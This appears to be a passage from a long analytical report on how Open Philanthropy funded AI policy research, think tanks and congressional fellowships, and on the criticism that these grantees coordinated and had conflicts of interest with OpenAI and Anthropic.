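Muehlhauser was cautious mainly because he was unsure whether a given change would help or do harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase that risk by giving an advantage to countries that have lower safety standards and cooperate less. Faster AI development might make politics easier by raising economic growth, or it might leave too little time to prepare safeguards.

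A footnote shows what this does to the value of a grant. Suppose that $1 million has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. The expected value is each outcome multiplied by its probability:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit

Now suppose that the chance of a large benefit is still 40%, but there is also a 20% chance of an equally large harm:

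0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit

The second grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but it is worth half as much, so its benefit per dollar may fall below a funder's minimum. If the minimum were, for illustration, one unit per $40,000, the first grant would pass and the second would fail. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy was still working out the threshold for its longtermist grants, so outsiders can't check which real proposals fell below it. Open Philanthropy practices what it calls hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. As Muehlhauser noted, a funder taking this approach can tolerate more grants that do nothing than grants that do damage.

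Muehlhauser did not apply these numbers to lobbying, but they can be applied to it. A campaign for a licensing law aims at one specific outcome, and if that outcome turns out to be harmful, a successful campaign makes things worse. A research report that nobody uses only wastes money. If research could never do harm, a study with a 20% chance of producing 100 units would be worth 20, the same as the campaign with a 40% chance of success and a 20% chance of harm.

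Research may also reveal whether a policy would help or harm. If a study could reliably show in advance whether the licensing law would backfire, the funder would drop the campaign in the bad case, and the expected value of campaigning would rise from 20 units to 40. The study would be worth up to 20 units, but only if somebody eventually acted on it, so a funder that always chose more research would never gain that value. Training people has a similar appeal, because a well-placed adviser can wait until the right policy becomes clearer.

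### Are research and talent safe?

The argument for research and talent over lobbying depends on research and talent carrying little risk of harm. Open Philanthropy's own writing gives several reasons to doubt this.

The funder responded to the worry that CSET might hasten premature regulation by saying that the center shared its caution. This may have been right, but it is a judgment about the people at CSET, and a funder could make the same judgment about a careful lobbying group.

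Muehlhauser also acknowledged a remaining risk. In the current copy of the essay, Open Philanthropy lists work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, including semiconductor studies, seminars for congressional staff and training for junior people. A footnote adds that each had presumably helped "by only a very small amount", and that some uncertainty typically remained about whether its effect was good or bad. The calculation is supposed to favor these kinds of work.

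Placing staff in government passes the uncertainty about which policies are good from the funder to the staff. Open Philanthropy says congressional fellows might draft legislation and build coalitions. A bill drafted by a fellow can backfire as badly as one drafted by a lobbyist. The funder does not choose the bill, which matters for ethics and tax law but does not change the odds that the bill is a mistake. Placement has positive value only if fellows push policy in a good direction more often than in a bad one. That is plausible if they know more than the people they replace, but it depends on an assumption about how knowledge affects policy, and nobody has measured that effect.

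In 2021 a reader suggested to Muehlhauser that equipping officials to make good decisions was an intermediate goal nearly everyone could accept. He replied that there was no consensus even about making government generally smarter on AI policy. Some doubters thought it would not matter much, and others thought it might do harm.

The best defense of research and talent is that they keep options open. An analyst can change her mind when the evidence changes, whereas Congress seldom repeals a law. I find this convincing, but it suggests only that the risk is smaller and easier to correct, not that it is zero. Even a modest chance of harm matters, because the calculation depends on the difference between the chances of benefit and harm. A research grant with a 30% chance of producing 100 units and a 10% chance of destroying 100 is also worth 20. To rank research above lobbying, a funder needs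 an estimate of harm for both. Muehlhauser's essay gives neither, so the arithmetic explains why the funder leaned toward research but doesn't prove that it was right to.

### The same funder in other causes

Open Philanthropy faced the same tax law in every cause, so looking at its grants in other causes is one way to separate its preferences from the effects of that law. In 2017 it spent about $20 million on criminal justice reform, including what Karnofsky called "significant investments in grassroots advocacy". It also funded campaigns on behalf of farm animals. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* lists grants to Real Justice PAC, a political action committee, and to the campaign for Proposition 12, a California ballot measure on the housing of farm animals that voters approved in November 2018.

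Open Philanthropy also thought that advocacy worked. It believed that its largest criminal justice grantee had played a significant role in passing two Illinois laws. The state's advisory council expected one of them to cut the prison population by 4,000 by 2025. Campaigners for cage-free eggs had won pledges from all of the 25 largest US grocers, and Open Philanthropy believed that its money had probably sped up those pledges. This record shows that it had no general objection to political work and knew how to fund it, so tax law cannot be the main reason it funded so little lobbying on AI.

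The funder also had more evidence about whether its work in these causes did good or harm. In September 2017 it published a report by David Roodman, who concluded that reducing imprisonment at typical US margins would probably have no net effect on crime. A report by Ajeya Cotra found that the benefits of cage-free housing for hens probably outweighed a possible short-term rise in deaths. Either study could have shown that the campaigns were doing harm. Researchers in 2017 could not have run a comparable test of regulation for future AI systems, because those systems did not exist yet.

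This comparison supports the sign uncertainty explanation, but it also suggests that Open Philanthropy was willing to act on a confident guess about the sign. The grocers had made their pledges before Cotra's report came out, so Open Philanthropy paid campaigners before the sign was settled. A shortage of advocacy groups could also explain the difference between the causes, either alone or together with doubt about the goals. Criminal justice and animal welfare already had experienced groups that could take a large grant, while AI safety had almost none before 2023.

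### How the funder later explained itself

In 2021 Muehlhauser gave a more candid account, described as his personal view. He wrote that his program had struggled to find enough good grants to spend money as fast as it wanted, and he blamed three bottlenecks. First, he estimated that only a few thousand people in the world were primarily longtermist, and few of them had the skills for AI governance. Second, neither he nor others knew which goals were worth pursuing. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, he thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier. Third, it was hard to design research projects on which goals to pursue that people without a longtermist outlook could carry out.

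He expected people to make the most important decisions about AI during a period of perhaps 2 to 15 years, most likely beginning between 2025 and 2060. US technology and national security officials would be among those deciding. He therefore advised people who wanted to help to spend years building skill and credibility, so that they could act when the right policies became clearer, and he recommended the new fellowship as one route. Of his statements, this comes closest to a plan. Placement would come first, and influence over specific policies later. He did not specify who would campaign for those policies or how people would know when to begin.

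In 2024 Muehlhauser wrote to correct what he saw as misconceptions about his funder, which is a reason to read him with some care. He said that most of its AI funding had gone to developing talent and basic knowledge rather than to advocacy for specific interventions, because it was so uncertain about the size and timing of the risks and what would reduce them. He said that its AI staff spent almost no time promoting particular policies, that they funded many groups to develop, debate and advocate ideas, and that those groups sometimes wanted opposite things. But in the same statement he said that substantial regulatory guardrails on the leading AI companies were needed. He had now taken a position on at least one broad goal, though by his account of where most of the money had gone, the funder's spending had not yet shifted to match.

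Muehlhauser also described something closer to a deliberate division among donors. Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks, had helped to move tens of millions of dollars of their money within a year, and referred proposals to them that suited them better than Good Ventures. He thought that some policy groups would have more impact with money from elsewhere. This was loose planning, since the other donors made their own decisions and turned down most of the recommendations. Muehlhauser did not say that the referred proposals were for lobbying.

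A year later, Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen quoted the 2020 passage on regulation and faster development and wrote that "given this uncertainty" Open Philanthropy focused on academic research, new institutions and talent pipelines. The reasoning predates their summary. Open Philanthropy stated its fear of premature regulation when it made the CSET grant, and Muehlhauser set out the general argument in 2020. But the summary makes the early years look more orderly than the earlier documents do, because it omits the line of funding for "research and advocacy" and Muehlhauser's remark that spending depended on what opportunities appeared.

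Berger and Oehlsen also write that they saw disagreement among grantees as "a feature of our approach, not a bug." In 2020 Muehlhauser had made a more modest point, that the funder would support useful work whether or not the grantee cared about transformative AI. Tolerating disagreement is different from seeking it, and hindsight may have turned one into the other. (Muehlhauser's 2020 essay partly has the same problem, because it explains grants going back to 2015. The CSET grant page is better evidence of motive, since it sets out the reasons for one particular decision.)

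Some of the funder's goals had changed too. In 2019 it warned that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen called it very important for democracies to keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. The two views are compatible, but the emphasis has moved a long way in six years, which is a point in favor of the early caution about signs.

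By 2025 the funder could also name legislation it liked. Berger and Oehlsen include California's SB 53 and a federal proposal, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, among their examples of valuable work, though they note that Open Philanthropy funded only some of them. They now divide the program into three aims: seeing what AI systems can do, building safeguards, and increasing the number of capable people and organizations. This is much closer to a strategy than anything in the 2020 essay, but it still does not assign lobbying to one group and research to another.

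### A verdict on each meaning

The funders probably had no plan for the split. Open Philanthropy had no list of goals in 2020, treated its own breakdown of grants as guesswork, and could not have assigned roles to lobbying groups that did not yet exist. Private documents could change this conclusion. Muehlhauser said in 2021 that people had done a fair amount of unpublished work on intermediate goals, but that it had usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already agree with its conclusions. A private plan that met the same response is unlikely to have organized the field.

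The evidence is strong that Open Philanthropy deliberately favored research, institutions and talent. It gave its reasons before the main lobbying groups appeared and made grants that fit those reasons, although the timing and size of particular grants depended on whom it happened to find. Its justification was weaker than later accounts suggest, because it never showed that research and talent were free of the uncertainty that counted against lobbying.

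The idea that nobody planned the split explains the lobbying half better than the research half. Tallinn and the other donors made their own choices, and founders such as the Center for AI Policy's volunteers started groups without waiting for Open Philanthropy. The supply of advocacy groups seems to have mattered more than tax law, but it does not fully explain the split either. If a shortage of these groups had been all that held Open Philanthropy back, its spending on them should have grown quickly once they appeared in 2023. It did back Americans for Responsible Innovation, but advocacy remained a small part of its published AI grants.

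## How the parts coordinated

Critics say Open Philanthropy's grantees worked together, while the grantees say they reached their own conclusions. Organizations can work together without anyone having planned the group as a whole. The two sides often mean different things by coordination, and each meaning requires different evidence.

| Form of coordination | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Instruction from a funder | A grant condition, message or witness showing that the donor told a grantee what to recommend |
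| A shared donor | Grant records, plus signs that recipients differ from similar groups without the money |
| People who move between organizations | Career records, plus signs that someone carried a proposal along or hired former colleagues |
| Informal exchange of drafts | Emails, circulated documents, or shared wording that nobody had published |
| Independent agreement | The same position among people with no tie to the donor, or before the money arrived |

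Grant records show that two groups share a donor, but not that the donor told either of them anything. The forms of coordination also overlap. Two former colleagues with the same donor may swap drafts of a proposal that each would have supported anyway. An outsider who sees only the matching proposals cannot tell which link mattered.

### People who moved

Jason Matheny connects more of these organizations than anyone else. He left CSET for senior technology posts in the Biden White House, where he served from March 2021 to June 2022. He took over RAND in July 2022, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's short biography, *Jason Matheny*.

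The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses government records to show that Matheny brought his CSET colleague Benjamin Buchanan, who ran the center's CyberAI project, into the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it each month, so taxpayers paid for his work rather than CSET's donors. Buchanan then helped design the limits on exporting advanced chips to China, a subject CSET had published on.

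The records show who hired whom. The claim that Buchanan brought the preferences of CSET or its donor with him is an inference, and he rejects it, saying he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." The newspaper, though critical of the arrangement, notes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

Some of the links are older than the grants to CSET. Matheny once directed the intelligence agency IARPA. Jeff Alstott managed programs there and later worked under Matheny at RAND. Murdick, who succeeded Matheny at CSET, helped start one of IARPA's offices. Having all worked for IARPA may explain some of what the three had in common.

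The most direct link between the funder and a grantee is Helen Toner, who went from Open Philanthropy to CSET and now runs it. Zwetsloot went from CSET to Horizon, and so did Horizon's senior director for programs, according to the Washington Examiner. Matheny sat for a time on Horizon's advisory board, and Horizon placed fellows at both CSET and RAND. The same few people therefore helped choose fellows and run the places where some of them worked, though each host decided whom to take.

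Matheny had described a strategy of this kind before CSET existed. In a 2017 talk to an effective altruism forum, he said there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions" and that even fairly junior officials could have great influence. He also recommended working for government contractors and think tanks. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* quotes an unnamed former Defense Department official as saying that Matheny has since been "very deliberate about inserting personnel" who share his fears. RAND replied that he wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service. The talk is good evidence that Matheny wanted like-minded people in government, but he did not propose a common policy for them to pursue. The claim that he later hired people for their views comes from an anonymous source.

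Reports of grantees working together directly are rarer. In October 2023, Matsakis reported, citing one unnamed person, that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had been coordinating with CNAS, which Open Philanthropy also funded. Neither group responded to her. Think tanks commonly comment on each other's drafts, so the coordination could have been routine. Other cooperation is public, such as RAND and METR's work on the Canary project.

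### The licensing proposal of 2023

The best-documented exchange of a draft took place on April 19, 2023, when Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties." Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made the email public that October, and RAND confirmed its contents.

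Alstott wrote that the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesman explained that the proposal was not yet final. That is plausible, since people in policy often circulate drafts for comment, but these recipients included congressional aides, who could act on the proposal while nobody outside could criticize it. It also lacked the formal review that RAND gives its published research.

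If Alstott wrote to the aides on RAND's time and asked them to support the proposal, the IRS would probably count that as direct lobbying. The published parts of the email don't show whether he did either. They do show that he was consulting people outside the longtermist circle, because the Omidyar Network was a funder with its own interests, not an Open Philanthropy grantee.

On the day of the email, Matheny testified to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He warned that using large models for cyber weapons, biological weapons and disinformation "poses grave risks" (FCW, *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn*, 2023). Two people from RAND were therefore raising the dangers of AI with Congress on the same day, though it is unknown whether they chose the day together.

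Politico reported that Matheny later recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. His written testimony of June 22, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), does not include licensing among its five recommendations. He asked that companies report very large training runs, that developers test large models before release, and that federal contracts require cloud providers to identify customers who train such models. His opening statement in the hearing transcript covers the same points. Either he endorsed licensing in answer to a question or Politico counted these requirements as a form of it.

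Alstott went further in his September testimony to a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). He proposed an independent assessment of the most advanced models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Models that failed "could be held" until their developers fixed the problems. Letting the government hold back models is close to licensing, though his written testimony did not use the word "license." In answer to a question, he spoke of giving a model "a green light or a red light."

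Politico treated Senator Mitt Romney's remark that the hearing had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul" as a sign that the message had been effective. The transcript, the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), weakens that interpretation because Romney said before any witness spoke that he was more terrified of AI than hopeful about it. The testimony confirmed a fear he already had, and he was responding to all three witnesses, not only to Alstott.

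That same month, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released their framework, which included licensing. Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow working on AI who had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and said the senator "makes his own, independent decisions on policy."

RAND confirmed the proposal, hearing records document the testimony, and Horizon's website identifies the fellow. The count of 40 aides who received the proposal comes from Alstott. It is an inference that the proposal reached Blumenthal's or Hawley's staff, that the fellow worked on the framework, and that the proposal or the fellow changed what the framework said. Politico did not name the aides or report any wording that the proposal and the framework shared.

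The senators also had other sources for the idea. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI, so a senator could have got the idea from him rather than from a RAND memo. The fellow's previous job makes any influence harder to trace, because he or she could have brought OpenAI's view, a personal view or no view at all. Paul Scharre of CNAS, whose work Open Philanthropy had supported with a 2020 grant, also came to advocate licensing. He, Matheny and Alstott worked at two grantee institutions and took the same position. Their agreement could reflect a shared donor, a shared draft or three separate judgments.

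A later complaint by Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy is evidence that this was not a well-run campaign. Green-Lowe believed that advocates had no concrete policy to offer Congress in spring 2023, but Alstott was circulating a detailed one that April. Either Green-Lowe thought little of Alstott's proposal, or people who badly wanted a licensing law did not know it existed.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

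There is stronger evidence that RAND helped with President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4 of the order required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. That month Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner.

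Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Matheny for details in a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing a December 2023 Politico report, Cruz wrote that RAND staff, including its senior information scientist, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. He added that a RAND spokesperson had described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025 RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers had supplied expertise at policymakers' request.

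These accounts can all be true, since the chief executive may have written nothing while his staff wrote a good deal. RAND's own statements establish that its researchers contributed, and the dispute is about how much of the text they wrote. Cruz's letter is a hostile source that relies on press reports for this point, and in much of it he accuses the administration of wanting to use AI rules to censor speech.

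Cruz also claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's September testimony. The order does match the testimony in places. Matheny in June and Alstott in September both proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, and the order used that number to decide which models companies had to report. But Matheny's testimony had been public for four months when the order was issued, so an official could have taken the number from it without seeing a private draft.

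The order did not match Alstott's proposal on the point closest to licensing. Alstott wanted the government to be able to hold back an unsafe model, but Cruz's own description of the order mentions records and safety evaluations that companies must submit, and no permission that they must obtain. RAND's public proposals also differed from one another. Matheny suggested that companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, and three months later Alstott put the figure at more than 10,000.

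Open Philanthropy's role can only be inferred. Its 2023 gifts for emerging technology plausibly helped RAND have experts available when the White House asked for help. RAND's spokesman said that year's gifts had no bearing on its recommendations about long-term dangers. Cruz pointed to the gifts and to RAND's ties with AI companies, but he did not allege that Open Philanthropy had requested the order or seen a draft, though he had reason to make that charge.

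President Trump revoked the order within days of returning to office in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed one that asks, but does not require, companies to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In KIOS's *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review* (2026), Alondra Nelson, who led Biden's White House science office for a time, said an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. She called the order "something of a sea change" for an administration that had promised to leave AI alone. She thought Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could quickly find computer security weaknesses, had prompted it.

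If Nelson is right, an administration with little sympathy for effective altruists came to support early government access because of what a model could do. This is some evidence that it reached that position independently, but RAND and others had been recommending tests before release for three years, so officials looking for a response in 2026 could pick up an idea already familiar in Washington.

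### The critics' case

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the people Open Philanthropy funds are "so organized" and "so homogenous in their ideology" that they coordinate far better than those who want Congress to deal with the present harms of AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, compared the Open Philanthropy-funded group to former Google chief Eric Schmidt's Washington network, saying both used the same playbook of "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding."

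The placements in the Senate support this. In autumn 2023 Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on three senators for AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. At least two of those fellows attended the closed forum in September where senators heard from technology executives and researchers. (Young's office said that its fellow dealt mainly with biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy.)

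Alstott's Senate hearing is another example. The other two witnesses were Murdick of CSET and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. All three witnesses' institutions had received grants from Open Philanthropy.

The funder also had some influence over who applied to be a fellow. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts," but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The language about shared interests later disappeared from Horizon's page on the program. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that the funder had played no active part in screening or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were still its consultants.

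The parts can coordinate without anyone giving orders. A donor funds several institutions because their leaders take a certain danger seriously, and those leaders recruit people they know. A senator reads about the danger in a think tank's report, hears about it from a witness and discusses it with a fellow on the staff. The senator may take these for three independent opinions, though all three people owe their positions partly to one donor's priorities. Venkatasubramanian thought this especially harmful because Congress has so little attention for technology. If it passes only one law on AI, whoever chose the topic will have largely won the policy debate.

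### Disagreement among grantees

Two grantees disagreed at the same hearing that supports the critics on funding. Alstott testified that existing AI could help terrorists and other nonstate actors plan attacks that cause pandemics. In *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023), the head of CSET argued that recent coverage of this danger "may exaggerate the threat." He wrote that anyone who wanted to do harm could already learn basic laboratory technique from online videos, and that chatbots were a convenience rather than "a game-changing enabler."

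They also differed on new powers for government. Alstott agreed that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, but wanted one of them, or a new one, to have authority to stop a model likely to kill millions. Murdick wanted Congress to begin with reports of actual harms and a review of the powers that agencies already had. He thought a new agency might be useful eventually but warned about the time and money it would take. He raised the idea of licensing users of some models, as drivers are licensed, rather than the companies that build them.

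RAND's own research later complicated its witness's claim. When Senator Maggie Hassan asked about AI and biological weapons, Alstott said that RAND's red-team experiment was still running and declined to discuss interim results. Four months later, RAND reported that access to a model made no statistically significant difference in the plans. This does not contradict Alstott outright, since a model can assist a planner without improving the plan much. But if RAND chose its findings to fit its policy advice, it would have had good reason to delay or soften that report.

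Berger and Oehlsen compare RAND's report with another grantee's paper, which found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. They acknowledge that the two studied somewhat different conditions, so both could be correct. A funder that wanted a single message on biological attack would be unlikely to have promoted the pair as an example of its approach.

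People with ties to the funder also disagreed about licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which Dustin Moskovitz had invested, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners." By Green-Lowe's account, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an Open Philanthropy grantee, concentrated on more moderate bills. Some Horizon fellows have published essays opposing heavy regulation of AI and the apocalyptic arguments for it.

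The disagreement over open models, which anyone can download and run, is less explicit. Alstott warned that once a developer publishes a model online, its spread "essentially cannot be stopped," and his proposed review would let the government act before then. By Murdick's reasoning, if chatbots mostly gather information that is already available, publishing one adds little to the danger of biological attack. But he did not apply this reasoning to open models in his written testimony, so the disagreement is partly inferred.

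On state bills, grantees differ mostly in how far they will go in advocacy. The lobbying arm of one grantee, the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored California's SB 1047, whereas CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy. Because CNAS does not oppose such bills, this difference is weaker evidence against coordination than the dispute over licensing.

These disagreements make it unlikely that the funder dictated positions, at least on licensing and biological attack. They do less to weaken the critics' argument about a shared donor. Murdick and Alstott disagreed about how much chatbots matter to a would-be bioterrorist, but Open Philanthropy's money had helped put both of them in a position to be asked. Raji complained that questions like this one crowd out bias, misinformation and privacy. That can happen even when the experts disagree, because senators still spend their time on the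 question.

The two did agree on one measure, requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. Their shared donor probably explains little of this agreement, because the Department of Health and Human Services had issued voluntary guidance on such screening in 2010, five years before Open Philanthropy began working on AI.

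## Conflicts of interest and disclosure

Analysts with the same donor can disagree in public and still have a conflict of interest, because a conflict depends on who pays a person and who stands to gain. The best-known charge of this kind against the fellowships comes from *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico's report of October 2023. It has four parts:

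- Fellows on outside salaries help to write laws on AI.
- The funder behind those salaries has views on what the laws should contain.
- The funder also has ties to companies that the laws would govern.
- Nobody tells the public.

Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's congressional oversight work, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest. He said they also should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where the funder might gain. He described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest.

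David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado who for years chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about concealment. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their links to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism and the AI companies. He compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a nominally separate foundation to fund foreign policy experts in congressional offices. "There should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming from," he said. Disclosure would resolve much of Skaggs's concern, but Stretton would also keep fellows from working on some subjects.

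### Do fellows help write the laws?

The fellows do substantive policy work. Open Philanthropy listed drafting legislation and educating members among a congressional fellow's tasks. The Washington Examiner found two profiles on Horizon's website that mention export controls. One fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did work "supporting export controls". The other studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government.

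Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also hosted a fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defense bill. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had been involved.

Most of the offices that answered Politico said their fellows were supervised. Senator Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee said much the same of its own. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and that the committee had since hired the fellow full-time. With supervision, somebody accountable to voters makes the decision, but a fellow can still influence which options the senator sees. An office that wanted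 no such influence would have little reason to take a fellow. Neither newspaper linked a named Horizon fellow to the text of a particular AI bill.

### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Mathews and Goldman 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*). Helen Toner of CSET was also on the board, until November 2023. Sam Altman had also led a $50 million investment in Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company, in 2016. But Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the 2017 grant was "to support work on AI safety, not an equity investment", so OpenAI's later growth did not make the funder richer. The connection is looser today. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to run its work on AI for disease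 prevention, and Alexander Berger told an interviewer that the two organizations compare notes, according to The Next Web.

The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz joined its $124 million funding round in 2021. When Politico published its report, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI governance grants, was one of Anthropic's four directors, though Levine said Muehlhauser held no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once roomed with her brother Dario, its chief executive. Jason Matheny had just joined the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board. RAND said it had reviewed the seat for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee".

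Two of these ties have since ended. Matheny left the trust in December 2023, and Anthropic said he did so to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Muehlhauser left the board in 2024. The trust kept a link to effective altruism, since a later list of three trustees, copied by Longterm Wiki, includes the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Karnofsky, previously a funder whose wife worked at Anthropic, joined the company himself in January 2025. He was hired to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from powerful models, and led the rewrite published in February 2026. His household's stake in Anthropic is much larger than Moskovitz's. Forbes estimated that each co-founder, including his wife, Daniela Amodei, holds about 1.8% of the company, which would be worth nearly $7 billion at the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Amodei and the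 other co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any gains from Anthropic would go back into his philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner, he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A law that helps Anthropic can no longer enrich him through those shares, though it can still give his charity more to spend. The transfer changes less than it seems to, because he had already promised to give the gains away.

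People also disagree about whether the laws would help Anthropic. Deborah Raji argued that a licensing regime would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models burden only companies with vast resources. A compliance cost that only the leaders pay puts them at a disadvantage, but it also discourages companies that hope to catch up. Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed licensing, which is some evidence that the company did not expect to profit from it.

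The financial argument is stronger for chip exports. Shortly after President Trump returned to office, Anthropic urged his administration to keep the export controls, citing national security. Controls on chip sales to China also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the policy that many of the funder's grantees favored should also raise the value of the funder's shares. The size of the benefit is uncertain. Altman has argued that American firms are not currently short of high-end chips, and if he is right, a law like Banks's would gain them little.

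### Money interests and policy interests

Government rules treat a funder's *financial interest* in a decision very differently from its *policy interest*. A funder has a financial interest if the decision could make it richer, and a policy interest if it cares about the outcome but has no money at stake.

| Where the fellow works | The payer could gain money | The payer only wants a certain policy |
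|---|---|---|
| Federal agency, on loan from an employer | The fellow must stay out of matters in which that employer has a financial interest | No equivalent ban |
| House office | The office should not assign duties that benefit the sponsor, even indirectly | Unclear whether a welcome policy counts as a benefit |
| Think tank | The think tank's own policy applies | The think tank's own policy applies |

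Horizon employs no lobbyists for AI companies and sells no product that an AI law would affect, so the rules on financial interests have little to apply to. The agency rule covers the interests of the fellow's employer. Moskovitz was a donor to Horizon, and the rule does not obviously cover his interests. Skaggs's example of an arm's-length foundation illustrates this gap.

Stretton's standard would cover both columns of the table, so it is much stricter than the existing rules. Applied literally, it would end many fellowships that few people object to. According to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), Travis Moore, a former House aide, modeled TechCongress on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows program, which brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. A health foundation has views on health policy, and if that kept its fellows off health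 bills, Congress would have doctors who could not use what they know. It would be easier to defend a narrower rule that kept fellows off a bill only if it would noticeably change the value of their main donor's investments. In 2023 that rule would have raised a real question about Horizon's fellows, but none about those of most scientific societies.

The members of Congress these fellows work for face looser conflict-of-interest rules than outside experts on loan to an agency. At least 106 members or their immediate families hold investments in AI companies or their suppliers, and at least 44 of those members sit on committees that handle AI, chips or trade with China, according to The Nation's *How Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom*. No law prohibits this. These investments make it odd to treat the fellows as the main way AI money could bias a vote, though they don't excuse conflicts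 of interest among fellows.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy also replied that other groups, including TechCongress and the AAAS, pay for fellows. This shows that Congress accepts the practice, but it doesn't rule out conflicts of interest. Critics have made the same complaint about other funders. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the White House science office requesting records about fellows paid by the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit with ties to Eric Schmidt, and raised "potential conflicts of interest concerns" (Grassley). COSSA's *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows* traces his inquiry to an earlier Politico report on Schmidt's influence.

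A better defense is that the alternative may be worse, because an office without its own expert has to rely on company briefings. Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted there, broadly welcomes privately funded fellowships, but asks why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Congress once had its own experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. Funding a similar office would be the cleanest way to remove the conflict. The original cost $22 million a year when it closed, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million.

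### Did the program screen for beliefs?

Zwetsloot told Politico that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and that it does not direct fellows to particular offices. The last point is consistent with the matching process, in which fellows approach hosts and hosts decide.

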